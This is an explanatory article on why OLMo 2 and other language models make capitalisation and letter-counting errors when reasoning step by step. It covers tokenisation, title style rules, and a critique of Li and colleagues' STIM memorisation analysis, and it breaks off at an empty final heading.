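# Why language models get capitalisation and counting wrong when they reason step by step

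## How models read text and answer in steps

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the language model OLMo 2 to capitalise 1,500 book titles written in lower case. The model got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 26.7% right when it first wrote out intermediate steps.

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing, from which it learns what text tends to follow other text. It can therefore answer questions, since an answer is one way of continuing a question. Capitalising a title is a surface-form task, which means it concerns the written form of a text (its letters, their case, the number of words or items) and not its meaning. Such tasks are easy for people, and writing out steps has often improved models' answers, so a fall of about sixty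 points is hard to explain without knowing something about how models read and produce text.

### Tokens

A fixed procedure called the tokeniser cuts text into tokens, each often a word or a piece of a word, and replaces every token with a number, so a language model receives numbers instead of letters. The numbers refer to entries in a vocabulary, which lists all the tokens the model can take in or produce (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026, *How Long Is a Piece of String?*). *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual size of this vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each entry has its own embedding, a long list of numbers that is adjusted during training and represents the token in the model's calculations but does not record its spelling.

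Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) describes as a form of compression. A program starts from single characters, counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols in a large sample of text and joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. Common sequences of letters end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. The joins form an ordered list of rules. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that the tokeniser splits a new text by starting from single characters and applying those rules in order.

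The tokeniser cl100k, which OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, splits the word "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". It starts with ten separate letters and applies its rules to join them until no rule joins any piece to its neighbour. The model receives the pieces as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, which don't show that "str" contains one r and "berry" contains two. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 uses a vocabulary borrowed from cl100k, so the word is split the same way for that model.

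Other tokenisers split "strawberry" differently. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw" and "berry" as the typical split. Longer words vary more. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model, six in GPT-5 and nine in early Llama models. A space can also change the split, since GPT-4o's tokeniser turns "strawberry" with a space before it into one token, number 101830. Newer models still split text into tokens. In a post on token counting, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a test in which seven OpenAI models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave identical token counts for all 31 sample texts, so they probably share a tokeniser.

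### Capital letters

A token in an ordinary vocabulary is a fixed string of characters, so "victory" and "Victory" cannot be the same token. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, note that "The", "the" and "THE" are typically separate entries, and that a model learns each entry's embedding from that entry's own occurrences. Each of these three forms can also appear with or without a space in front, so a word can have six forms. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, the cl100k vocabulary stores 3,784 as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each.

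*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example of how capitalisation changes tokens in the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2. The word "is", with its preceding space, has the number 603, and "Is" has the number 2125. The word "string" is one token, but "sTRIng" is three.

A person capitalises a word by changing the shape of one letter, but a model usually has to choose a different vocabulary entry, which it can do only because it has learned in training which entries go together. Land and Meister tested one exception, a scheme that puts a separate code for capitals before a lower-case word, so that a model capitalises the word by adding the code. They based the scheme partly on Land's earlier reconstruction of the tokeniser in Anthropic's Claude.

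Models respond to case when they read text. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, put the relevant words of a passage in capitals and the rest in lower case. Every model they tested that answered without first writing out long reasoning gave the capitalised words more weight in its attention mechanism, the part of the calculation that draws on other tokens in the text. This did not reliably improve accuracy.

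### One token at a time

A model produces text by calculating a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, based on everything written so far. The software running the model picks one entry, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end. The calculation then repeats with the longer text. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Spain. The model adds "The", takes the question plus "The" as its new input, adds "capital", and continues until it reaches "Madrid", after six predictions. Writing the same answer letter by letter would take 25, and needing fewer predictions is the main reason for using tokens.

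Every token a model writes, right or wrong, stays in the input for its later predictions. The model can write a correction further on, but in this procedure it cannot erase the mistake.

### Direct and step-by-step answers

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a direct answer as output containing only the answer. In a step-by-step answer, or chain of thought ("CoT"), the model writes other text before the answer. An experimenter can ask for either, for instance by telling the model to answer immediately or to "think step by step".

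Another way is to put solved examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt. A "four-shot" prompt has four demonstrations, and a "zero-shot" prompt has none. Li and colleagues used five for each version of the title task. In the direct version, the demonstration for "cartoons for victory" immediately gives "Cartoons for Victory". The step-by-step version states a rule for titles and goes through the three words one at a time before giving the finished title.

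Many recent models reason step by step without being prompted to, because their developers have trained them to reason at length. In thinking mode, a model writes a long working text and then an answer. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows several examples in which a pair of markers separates the two. In one example, the model is asked how many strawberries it takes to collect nine r's. After its working text, it answers three, since "strawberry" has three r's. In both thinking mode and a prompted chain of thought, the model's intermediate text becomes input for the text that follows, although the training behind them differs.

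### Why steps usually help

If a model spells out "strawberry", the letters hidden inside three tokens become separate tokens that later calculations can use. The model must first know the spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested this by giving four models a few examples, such as "hello" followed by its five letters, and then asking them to spell a single token. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, while Amber, an older-style model with a small vocabulary, spelled 58.86% correctly. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each model had to spell tokens from its own vocabulary. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later ones.

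Hiraoka and Inui also trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict a token's letters from its embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter in over 80% of cases but were steadily less accurate for later letters. Most of the spelling seems to emerge in later stages of the model's calculation. A model must therefore learn to spell, and it can get a token's spelling wrong even when it handles the meaning correctly.

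Written steps also store intermediate results. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) bases its account of counting on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before each prediction, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another. Counting item by item needs more successive operations as the list grows. A model that writes "one", "two", "three" as it counts records the tally in the text and can use it in the next round of calculation.

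In one experiment, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to count the a's in random strings of the letters a and b. In one format the letters ran together, so the tokeniser usually merged two to four of them into one token. In another, quotation marks and commas kept every letter in its own token. Each figure below is the percentage of correct answers over 1,000 strings.

| Letters in the string | Chunks, direct | Chunks, with steps | Separate letters, direct | Separate letters, with steps |
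|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Separating the letters barely improved direct answers on strings of more than 20 letters, so the tally mattered a great deal. But on chunked strings of that length, the model did worse with steps than without. Keeping a count does not help much if the model has misjudged what it is counting. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of tokenisation, since quotation marks and commas also make a string longer and change its appearance. *CharBench* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how far tokenisation explains errors on ordinary words.

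Sprague and colleagues searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared answering with and without steps, making 1,218 comparisons in total. Steps raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, performance averaged 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. The symbolic category covers tasks that involve manipulating symbols by rules a program could execute, such as sorting words. Capitalising a title nearly fits that description, apart from disagreements over small words, so steps would be expected to help. However, an average over many tasks can hide a few on which steps make performance worse.

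### What can go wrong in the steps

A step-by-step answer contains more tokens than a direct answer, and so more chances of a mistake. Suppose that each token had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance of getting *n* tokens all right would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 95% for five tokens and 37% for a hundred. The real risk is smaller, because much of the wording in a step can change without making the answer wrong, and a model may correct a mistake later in its answer.

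Much of the additional text consists of copying, and copying can go wrong even with a ten-letter word. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) prints an answer in which a model spells "strawberry" as s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r, swapping two letters and leaving off the y. The model then gives the word's length as eight, nine and ten letters in turn, and returns to eight even after spelling the word correctly. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints an example in which the question contains the misspelling "strawberrry". The model first copies the word without the extra r. It then copies it accurately and correctly counts four r's, but later reverts to the usual spelling and starts to question its result. These two examples do not show how common such slips are.

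A model may also begin its steps from a bad rule. Once it writes down a rule for capitalising titles, the rule becomes part of its input, and the model may then apply it to every word. If the rule covers short conjunctions but not prepositions, it gives no guidance on "of" or "in". A model that answers directly can follow the way titles usually look without stating a rule.

The final answer also has to agree with the steps, but it does not always do so. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* includes an answer in which an unmodified model spells S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly, reports finding one R, and in the next step gives the total as two. The model miscounted even though it had written each letter as a separate token.

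### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether steps help or harm, an experimenter has to test the same model on the same items with and without steps. The prompts should otherwise differ as little as possible. If only the step-by-step demonstrations state a rule, for example, a difference in accuracy could come from the rule. Sprague and colleagues add that steps use more computation, so a truly fair test would allow the model an equal amount when it answers directly, perhaps by combining its answers to several prompts.

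The choice of test words also matters, because a model may recall the answer for a famous word, and a correct direct answer would then be a poor baseline for judging the effect of reasoning in steps. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models of November 2025 could say how many r's "strawberry" has when asked plainly, but still made errors on slight variations, such as a spelling with an additional r. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question.

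Both conditions also need the same scoring. Exact match is clear and easy to automate, but it can reject a title that follows a different, acceptable style. Step-by-step answers are also harder to score because the scoring program must first find the answer within a longer text. If it picks the wrong phrase, it marks a correct answer as wrong.

Finally, the experimenter should report how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 items right when it answers directly and 60 when it answers in steps. It may have corrected ten answers and spoiled none, or corrected forty and spoiled thirty. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but someone deciding whether to ask for steps would want to know how many correct answers were spoiled.

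## Capitalising book titles: right directly, wrong in steps

Li and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model's written reasoning repeats patterns from its training text, and they chose OLMo 2 because that text is public and searchable. Capitalising titles was one of their four tasks, alongside school mathematics problems, arithmetic formulas and counting items in a list. Reasoning in steps raised the same model's accuracy on formulas from 33.3% to 89.8%. The title task was the only one in which steps lowered accuracy on the ordinary version.

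### Two requests for the same titles

The experiment used OLMo 2 13B Instruct, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. It used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the answers involved no random sampling.

Iwana, Rizvi and colleagues (2016) originally collected the titles for *Judging a Book by its Cover*, to train a program to guess a book's genre from its cover. Their dataset contains 137,788 books from 32 categories on Amazon.com. Li and colleagues kept the titles that were 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 words long and drew 300 at random from each group, so the average length was seven words.

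They made two requests for each lower-case title. The first was to change the string "so that it can be a title". The second was to capitalise only the first letter of the last word, so that "reasons to live" would become "reasons to Live". They call the first request the base version and the second, which is unusual, the long-tail version. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Request | Direct | With steps | Change |
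|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise as a title | 87.5 | 26.7 | −60.8 |
| Capitalise only the last word | 47.8 | 53.1 | +5.3 |

For the first request, the model got about 1,310 titles right directly and about 400 right in steps, so steps must have spoiled at least 910 titles the model could capitalise directly. The number could be as high as 1,100 if steps also corrected every title the model had got wrong directly. For the second request, steps produced a net gain of about 80 titles but may have spoiled anywhere from none to about 700. Li and colleagues report only the overall percentages.

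The direct score on the second request is surprisingly low for a request that needs no judgement about small words. This is probably because "reasons to Live" is unlike ordinary writing, so a model that has learned from millions of normal titles and sentences tends to begin with a capital R.

### What the demonstrations ask for

Li and colleagues print one of the five demonstrations, "cartoons for victory", for each request and each format. Every prompt includes an instruction to finish with a sentence beginning "So the answer is".

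In the direct format, the demonstration consists of that final sentence alone. For the second request, it gives "cartoons for Victory".

The step-by-step demonstration for the first request begins with the rule that major words are capitalised but short conjunctions stay in lower case unless they come first or last. It then has a separate sentence for each word, including one in which "for" becomes "for".

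The step-by-step demonstration for the second request is much shorter. It identifies "victory" as the last word, changes it to "Victory" and gives the finished string. It contains no rule about kinds of words.

For an eleven-word title, the first format requires the model to write out eleven decisions and then copy all eleven results into the final title. The second format requires only one decision, although the model still has to copy the other ten words unchanged. Steps lowered accuracy when they involved many decisions and raised it slightly when they involved one.

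When the model answers the first request directly, it also decides whether to capitalise each word, but it does so while writing a title. After "Cartoons", lower-case "for" is a common continuation. In the step-by-step format, the model decides within a sentence about the word "for", one of a series of similar sentences, most of which turn a lower-case word into a capitalised one. That pattern could encourage a capital F. This is an inference from the prompts, since the faulty answers that Li and colleagues print in full come from arithmetic and counting.

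### Error rates for single words

Small risks multiply across the words of a title as they do across tokens, since a title counts as correct only if every word is correct. The following calculation is an illustration and not a finding of the paper. It again assumes independent errors, with the same chance *p* of being right for each word. For a seven-word title, the two accuracies imply:

- direct: *p* = 0.875^(1/7), or about 98%
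- with steps: *p* = 0.267^(1/7), or about 83%

The model would get about one word in 50 wrong when it answers directly and about one in six when it uses steps, which is enough to produce the whole sixty-point fall.

Using the average length is a slight simplification, because the model is more likely to get a short title right than a long one. With equal numbers of titles at the five lengths, per-word accuracy comes to about 81% for step-by-step answers and stays at 98% for direct ones. At 81%, the model would get about 53% of three-word titles right but only 10% of eleven-word titles.

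Li and colleagues describe the steps in this task as relatively independent of one another, which gives the calculation some support. But the errors are probably not spread evenly across the words. Almost any writer would capitalise "victory" in a title, but handling "for" correctly takes some knowledge of convention. If a seven-word title had two small words and the model made mistakes only on those, an accuracy of 26.7% would imply that it got each small word right about 52% of the time. A model could also score low by making the same mistake consistently. If it capitalised every preposition, it would fail every title with a preposition in the middle, however well it handled the other words. The overall accuracy is compatible with all of these patterns.

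### Recall of known titles

Li and colleagues suggest that models can retrieve the correct answers for "well-known book titles" when answering directly, but that the intermediate text in step-by-step answers creates more opportunities for "spurious generations", meaning continuations that follow a familiar pattern but do not fit the task. They support the claim about step-by-step answers with memorisation scores, which measure how closely a model's preferences among next tokens follow those tokens' frequencies in the training text.

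The experiment does not establish the first part. Li and colleagues selected titles by length and then at random, not by fame. The categories in Iwana and colleagues' dataset include calendars, test preparation and medical books. One title printed in the prompts is "simple explanation of work ideas", which few people would call well known.

Random selection does not rule out recall either. A little-read book may still appear on many bookshop and library pages, so a model may have seen its title often. Li and colleagues could have checked this, because they could search the training text for any phrase. They used word frequencies to choose the fruit names for their counting task but do not report how often the book titles occur. If direct accuracy were much higher for frequent titles than for titles that never occur, recall would be a good explanation.

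The model may instead have learned how to capitalise titles in general. Titles and headings are common in ordinary text, and a model can learn from them that "of" usually stays in lower case without remembering any particular book. It may also have been trained on the task directly. A dataset page on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and training data, shows exercises that begin "Please capitalize where necessary" and give the corrected text immediately. One changes "transfer from la tania to chambery (cmf) airport" to "Transfer from La Tania to Chambery (CMF) airport". Public training material therefore includes examples of restoring capitals without intermediate steps, although this one doesn't use title style, since "airport" stays in lower case, and the page does not establish that OLMo 2 learned from these exercises.

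The last-word results fit both accounts. A model that has memorised "Reasons to Live" as a title would tend to write it that way even when asked for "reasons to Live", and so would a model that has only learned how titles are usually capitalised.

The second part of the explanation is more plausible but incomplete. Steps do create more opportunities for error, but they also lengthened the answers in the formula task, where accuracy rose by more than fifty points. With a formula, the benefit of writing down intermediate results can outweigh the added risk. A title has no intermediate results, because deciding how to write "for" does not help the model with "victory". This would explain why steps bring little benefit, but not why the model gets one word in six wrong.

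### The rule in the demonstration

The rule itself may be one cause, though Li and colleagues do not discuss this. It mentions short conjunctions (joining words such as "and" or "but"), but "for" is a preposition in "Cartoons for Victory". UNC Charlotte's *Title Formatting*, a guide to American Psychological Association (APA) style, lists "for" as both a conjunction and a preposition, because it can also join clauses. The demonstration's rule therefore does not explain why "for" is in lower case, unless the reader takes it to be a conjunction.

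The rule becomes less helpful with longer titles. A publisher would normally print another title in the printed prompts, "the roots of hinduism: the early aryans and the indus civilization", as "The Roots of Hinduism: The Early Aryans and the Indus Civilization". The rule directly covers only one of its small words, "and", so the model has to classify "of" and the last "the" as major or minor. If it treats everything except conjunctions as major, it will write "The Roots Of Hinduism: The Early Aryans and The Indus Civilization", with two errors. If it treats "the" as minor, it may also leave the first word after the colon in lower case, because the rule makes an exception only for the first and last words of the whole title.

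The paper does not print the other four demonstrations, which may have shown the model what to do with such words, so it is unclear how much harm the rule did. But the rule appears only in the step-by-step format, and some of the 60.8-point fall may be due to the rule rather than to writing out steps.

A smaller difference between the printed prompts is that the direct demonstration puts the title in double quotation marks, while the step-by-step demonstration for the same request uses single ones. Single quotation marks could be confusing in a title that contains an apostrophe. The difference is unlikely to explain a fall of sixty points, but it would be easy to remove.

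### Scoring and title styles

Li and colleagues do not say in the paper how they decided whether a capitalised title was correct. The description of their public code lists one reference string per title for each request and a program that marks the model's answers, but not the program's matching rule. The comparison must at least be case-sensitive, since otherwise a title left entirely in lower case would pass. They most likely used exact match, since each title has a single reference.

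That method can reject a title in another accepted style, and styles differ mainly in how they treat prepositions. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Headlines and Titles of Works*, a page by the editors of a leading American style guide, explains that the manual's 1969 edition put prepositions in lower case "regardless of length". Many other guides capitalise the longer ones, and the editors admit the rules have always been "a little bit arbitrary". They changed their own rule in 2024, and The Chicago Manual of Style's *Preface* to the 18th edition recommends capitals for prepositions of more than four letters. APA style, as UNC Charlotte summarises it, lowercases only those of three letters or fewer.

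An article in Writer's Digest, *5 Changes That Matter From The Chicago Manual of Style, 18th Edition*, gives the example of "A River Runs through It", in which the old Chicago rule put "through", the longest word, in lower case. The table shows that title and two others under each of the three rules.

| Chicago, 1969 to 2024 | Chicago since 2024 | APA |
|---|---|---|
| A River Runs through It | A River Runs Through It | A River Runs Through It |
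| Much Ado about Nothing | Much Ado About Nothing | Much Ado About Nothing |
| A Room with a View | A Room with a View | A Room With a View |

No single way to capitalise these titles is correct everywhere. If the reference strings keep the capitals in Amazon's listings, as the description of the sampling suggests, they probably mix styles, because the books came from many publishers. The request for a string that "can be a title" is also loosely worded, and arguably allows any of these styles, even capitalising every word, as some software does.

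Still, the direct answers matched 87.5% of the same references, so the references cannot have been so eccentric that a sensible answer would usually fail. Differences of style can explain the fall in accuracy only to the extent that the steps moved the model from one style to another, for example from "with" to "With". The stated rule could allow this shift, since it does not tell the model to leave prepositions in lower case. Such an answer would differ from the reference in style, but the model would not have failed to capitalise. However, both Chicago and APA put "of" in lower case, so scoring that accepted either guide's style would still reject "The Roots Of Hinduism".

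Other scoring problems seem less likely to matter. Both formats end with the same sentence, so a program can find the final title the same way in both. The model also probably didn't run out of tokens. The example command in the public code, which is for the mathematics task, allows 512 new tokens, and an eleven-word title in the demonstrated format should need fewer than half of them.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

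The most informative first test would be to mark the model's existing answers word by word. If nearly all the errors fell on words such as "of", "the" and "with", the likely cause would be the stated rule or a difference of style. If the model also left nouns in lower case, dropped words or changed them, the length of the answer and the copying would be more likely causes. It would also be useful to record where each error first appears, because the model may write in its steps that "of" becomes "Of" and copy the mistake into the final title, or it may get the word right in its steps and then write something else in the title.

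Scoring the same answers against the single reference, and again against every form that a recognised style guide allows, would show how much of the fall comes from style. Results for each title length would test the calculation above, which predicts a steep drop between three words and eleven. Longer titles also contain more small words, so a consistent mistake about prepositions would hurt them more. It would therefore help to compare titles of the same length with and without prepositions.

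Testing recall would require invented titles, such as "the gardens of a northern harbour". A researcher could search the training text to confirm that they do not occur, and match them to the real titles in length and number of small words. If accuracy on direct answers stayed near 87.5%, the model would not need to remember particular books. A large drop would support Li and colleagues' explanation.

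Measuring the effect of the rule requires four sets of prompts, with direct and step-by-step answers each tested with and without a stated rule. In the direct prompts, the rule could come before the question so that the model still answers immediately. If step-by-step accuracy recovered when the rule was removed, the rule would be the main cause of the errors, but if accuracy stayed near 27%, the main cause would be the word-by-word format. A fifth set could state a complete rule, covering articles, conjunctions and prepositions, to test whether the model can apply a good rule.

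These tests should also include other models. Li and colleagues repeated their memorisation analysis on a smaller OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using capitalisation and one other task. They do not report that model's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the sixty-point fall was measured on only one model with one set of prompts.

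## Tracing wrong tokens to patterns in the training text

If a capital letter usually follows certain words in a model's training text, the model may write "Of" after those words even when a title needs "of". Li and colleagues developed STIM (Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization) to look for such patterns behind individual wrong tokens.

They examine individual tokens rather than whole answers because one wrong token can make everything after it wrong. In their opening example, a hunter killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars yesterday. Today he killed three fewer cougars than yesterday and three times as many wolves as cougars. The model calculates today's wolves as 3 × 3 instead of 3 × 12, so it gets a two-day total of 46 animals instead of 73.

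### From a wrong answer to a wrong token

For each of their four tasks, Li and colleagues drew 200 wrong and 200 correct step-by-step answers from the base set and the same numbers from the rarer or harder long-tail set. A second model, VersaPRM, scored every step from 0 to 1. It is a process reward model, trained to judge the separate steps of a solution. Li and colleagues treated the first step with a score below 0.9 as the first error and ignored later steps, since a later mistake may follow from an earlier one. They discarded wrong answers in which no step scored below 0.9. For comparison, they took the lowest-scoring step from each correct answer.

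GPT-4o then marked up to three wrong tokens in each faulty step. In the prompt, it was told that the step was wrong and asked to mark the tokens that independently made it wrong, leaving out any that were wrong only because of an earlier token.

### Comparing the model's preferences with frequencies

At each token, STIM takes the 20 candidates to which OLMo 2 gave the highest probabilities and counts how often each occurs in a comparable context in a large collection of text. It then uses the Spearman correlation, written ρ, to measure how well the ranking by probability agrees with the ranking by count. ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

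Li and colleagues call this correlation a memorisation score, although a model can have a high score without having memorised any particular passage. They calculate three versions, which differ in what counts as a comparable context. In the formulas, *P*(xᵢ) is the probability of candidate xᵢ given the whole text so far, and *f* is a count in the collection.

- **Local:** ρ between *P*(xᵢ) and *f*(w xᵢ). Here w is the text directly before the token, and *f*(w xᵢ) is the number of times that the candidate follows w. STIM makes w as long as it can, provided that w followed by the token the model wrote occurs at least once in the collection.
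- **Mid-range:** ρ between *P*(xᵢ) and *f*(S_mid, xᵢ). S_mid contains five tokens from the model's own answer, and *f* is the average number of times that the candidate occurs near them. To find the five, STIM looks for the shortest stretch of the answer that leads the model to write the same token, and picks the most influential tokens in it.
- **Long-range:** ρ between *P*(xᵢ) and *f*(S_long, xᵢ). S_long contains the five most influential tokens in the prompt, and *f* counts how often the candidate occurs near them.

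A separate program estimates the influence of each token by altering the text and measuring how the prediction changes. The token's overall score, STIM_max, is the highest of the three scores. Li and colleagues call the context that produced that score the token's dominant source.

### An example with five candidates

Suppose a model is capitalising "the art of war" and writes the faulty step "'of' becomes 'Of'". The table gives invented figures for five candidates. In the table, w stands for "becomes" followed by an opening quotation mark.

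| Candidate | Probability | Rank | Count after w | Rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of | 0.52 | 1 | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| of | 0.41 | 2 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| OF | 0.04 | 3 | 45 | 2 | 1 |
| Off | 0.02 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| On | 0.01 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

When no two candidates tie, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and n is the number of candidates. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the mid-range score were 0.3 and the long-range score −0.1, STIM_max would be 0.8 and the dominant source would be local. Li and colleagues would interpret this to mean that the words just before "Of" were the main influence on the mistake.

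But if the probabilities of "Of" and "of" were swapped, so that the model correctly wrote "of", ρ would still be 0.6 with the same counts. With 20 candidates and no ties, swapping the top two changes ρ by at most 0.03. Because ρ depends on the order of all 20 candidates, most of which the model was very unlikely to write, it hardly depends on whether the first is right.

The way STIM chooses w also tends to raise the local score. OLMo 2 used greedy decoding, so the token it wrote was always the most probable candidate, and the rule for w guarantees that this token has a count of at least one. If w is long, the other 19 candidates may have no matches, in which case the local score is about 0.38 whichever token the model wrote. The mid-range and long-range scores have no such guarantee. Li and colleagues do not report how often the other 19 candidates have no matches.

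### Which patterns scored highest

The table shows how often each context was the dominant source, as a percentage of the wrong tokens.

| Task and version | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation, base | 64.7 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Capitalisation, long-tail | 64.9 | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| Counting, base | 52.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Counting, long-tail | 66.3 | 20.7 | 13.0 |
| Word problems, base | 67.3 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
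| Word problems, long-tail | 47.4 | 29.9 | 22.7 |
| Formulas, base | 51.7 | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| Formulas, long-tail | 44.3 | 25.3 | 30.4 |

In every row, the local score was the highest more often than any other score. Li and colleagues conclude that local memorisation is often the "dominant driver of errors", and their strongest case is the base word problems. In one counting answer they print, about a list of fruits including "pitanga", the wrong total has a local score of 0.81.

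However, the local share in capitalisation is almost the same for both requests, although step-by-step reasoning greatly lowered accuracy on the first and slightly raised it on the second. A tendency to follow local patterns therefore cannot be the whole reason why reasoning in steps lowers accuracy on titles. High overall scores also do not appear to be a sign that steps do harm, since the scores were lower in capitalisation and counting than in word problems and formulas, and steps helped a great deal with formulas.

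### Finding wrong tokens from their scores

Li and colleagues also tested whether high scores could identify the wrong tokens in a faulty step. The table gives the percentage of steps in which GPT-4o had marked the token with the highest STIM_max, and the percentage in which it had marked at least one of the top three. The chance figures are the percentages expected from choosing tokens at random.

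| Task | Highest-scoring token | Chance | Any of top three | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 45.5 | 15.8 | 67.0 | 35.2 |
| Formulas | 41.0 | 20.9 | 68.0 | 40.7 |
| Counting | 21.0 | 10.1 | 45.5 | 37.7 |
| Capitalisation | 17.2 | 10.0 | 46.0 | 40.1 |

A chance level of 10% means about one wrong token in a step of ten. In capitalisation, the token that STIM scored highest was wrong in 17.2% of cases, so it was right, or at least not marked wrong, in more than four cases out of five. Even with only 200 answers, the standard error would be less than three points, so the improvement over chance is probably real. The gap for the top three tokens, 46.0% against 40.1%, could be luck. Someone checking titles by hand would save little time by starting with the highest-scoring tokens.

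The published figures also contain a small inconsistency. By Li and colleagues' formulas, precision and recall must be equal when only one token per step is considered, but they report 45.5% and 40.5% for word problems. The figures for capitalisation are nearly equal, at 17.2% and 17.5%.

The three separate scores are about equally good at finding errors. In capitalisation, the token with the highest local score was wrong in 18.0% of cases, compared with 15.5% for the mid-range score and 15.0% for the long-range score. In counting, the local score did worst, with 19.5% against 24.0% for each of the others. Local patterns were the dominant source for more than half of the wrong tokens in counting, meaning that the local score was the highest of the three, but this does not seem to make it the best guide to mistakes.

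Some of STIM's success on word problems may come from the kinds of tokens involved. In a step about wolves and cougars, GPT-4o is more likely to mark a number as wrong than the hunter's name. If numbers generally have higher scores than names and verbs, STIM would beat chance even if the scores were unrelated to the errors. It is plausible that numbers score higher, because small numbers are common in most texts and a model often prefers them. A stricter baseline would choose at random among tokens of the same kind, such as the numbers in the step.

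### The smaller model

When the analysis was repeated with OLMo 2 7B Instruct, local patterns were again the most common dominant source, but their shares were smaller. In capitalisation, they accounted for 47.6% of wrong tokens in the base set and 51.5% in the long-tail set. In word problems, the shares were 57.1% and 42.3%.

The scores were better at finding wrong tokens in the smaller model's titles. The highest-scoring token was wrong in 22.5% of capitalisation cases, compared with 8.9% by chance, and at least one of the top three was wrong in 50.5%, compared with 30.9%. For word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong in 46.0% of cases, compared with 17.3% by chance.

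The results therefore do not depend on one model's size. However, the two models share a design and most of their training data. Li and colleagues also used the same scoring models and text collection for both, so an error in either would affect both sets of results.

### What correct tokens would show

Li and colleagues report dominant sources only for wrong tokens. A local share of 65% means little without the share for correct tokens, because the nearest words are usually the best guide to the next word in fluent text. After "So the answer", for example, "is" is both the most familiar continuation and the correct one. If local patterns were also the dominant source for 65% of correct tokens, the result for titles would describe how the model writes in general and not explain its mistakes. If the share for correct tokens were 40%, the case for local patterns would be much stronger.

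This comparison would need little new work. STIM already scores the correct tokens in each faulty step because it ranks them against the wrong ones, and Li and colleagues also scored steps from correct answers. It would be fairest to compare tokens with the same role, such as the word after "becomes" in the steps for capitalising a title.

Li and colleagues compare the overall scores of correct and incorrect steps. Correct steps scored higher in the base sets, where the 7B model's mean STIM_max was 0.392 for correct steps and 0.356 for incorrect ones. Incorrect steps scored higher in the long-tail sets, with a mean of 0.468 compared with 0.443 for correct steps. They suggest that familiar patterns help the model with ordinary questions but mislead it on unusual ones.

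That reading is reasonable but fits the results for titles poorly. Steps did the most harm on the base version, where familiar patterns should have helped. The averages combine several tasks, and Li and colleagues say the advantage of correct steps is clearest in word problems and formulas, so capitalisation may not follow the same trend. The paper gives no separate figures for correct and incorrect steps in titles.

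### Labels from other models

The analysis relies on other models to pick both the faulty step and the wrong tokens. VersaPRM might give a correct but oddly worded step a score of 0.85, which would make it the "first error" in the analysis. Li and colleagues acknowledge that VersaPRM sometimes misjudges steps, so they counted how often GPT-4o found no wrong token in a step that VersaPRM had selected. This happened in 2.5% of capitalisation cases, 0.5% of counting cases and 2.0% of cases in the other two tasks. They take these low rates as evidence that VersaPRM's choices are reliable.

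The check is weak because the prompt stated that the step was wrong and required GPT-4o to choose at least one token. GPT-4o would probably have marked something in a correct step too. A better test would mix correct and faulty steps without labelling them, and count how often GPT-4o marked a token in the correct ones.

A simple program can check titles by comparing each word in the steps with the reference title, so a second model isn't needed to judge them. In counting, a program can likewise check whether the model has named the eighth item correctly.

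### The text behind the counts

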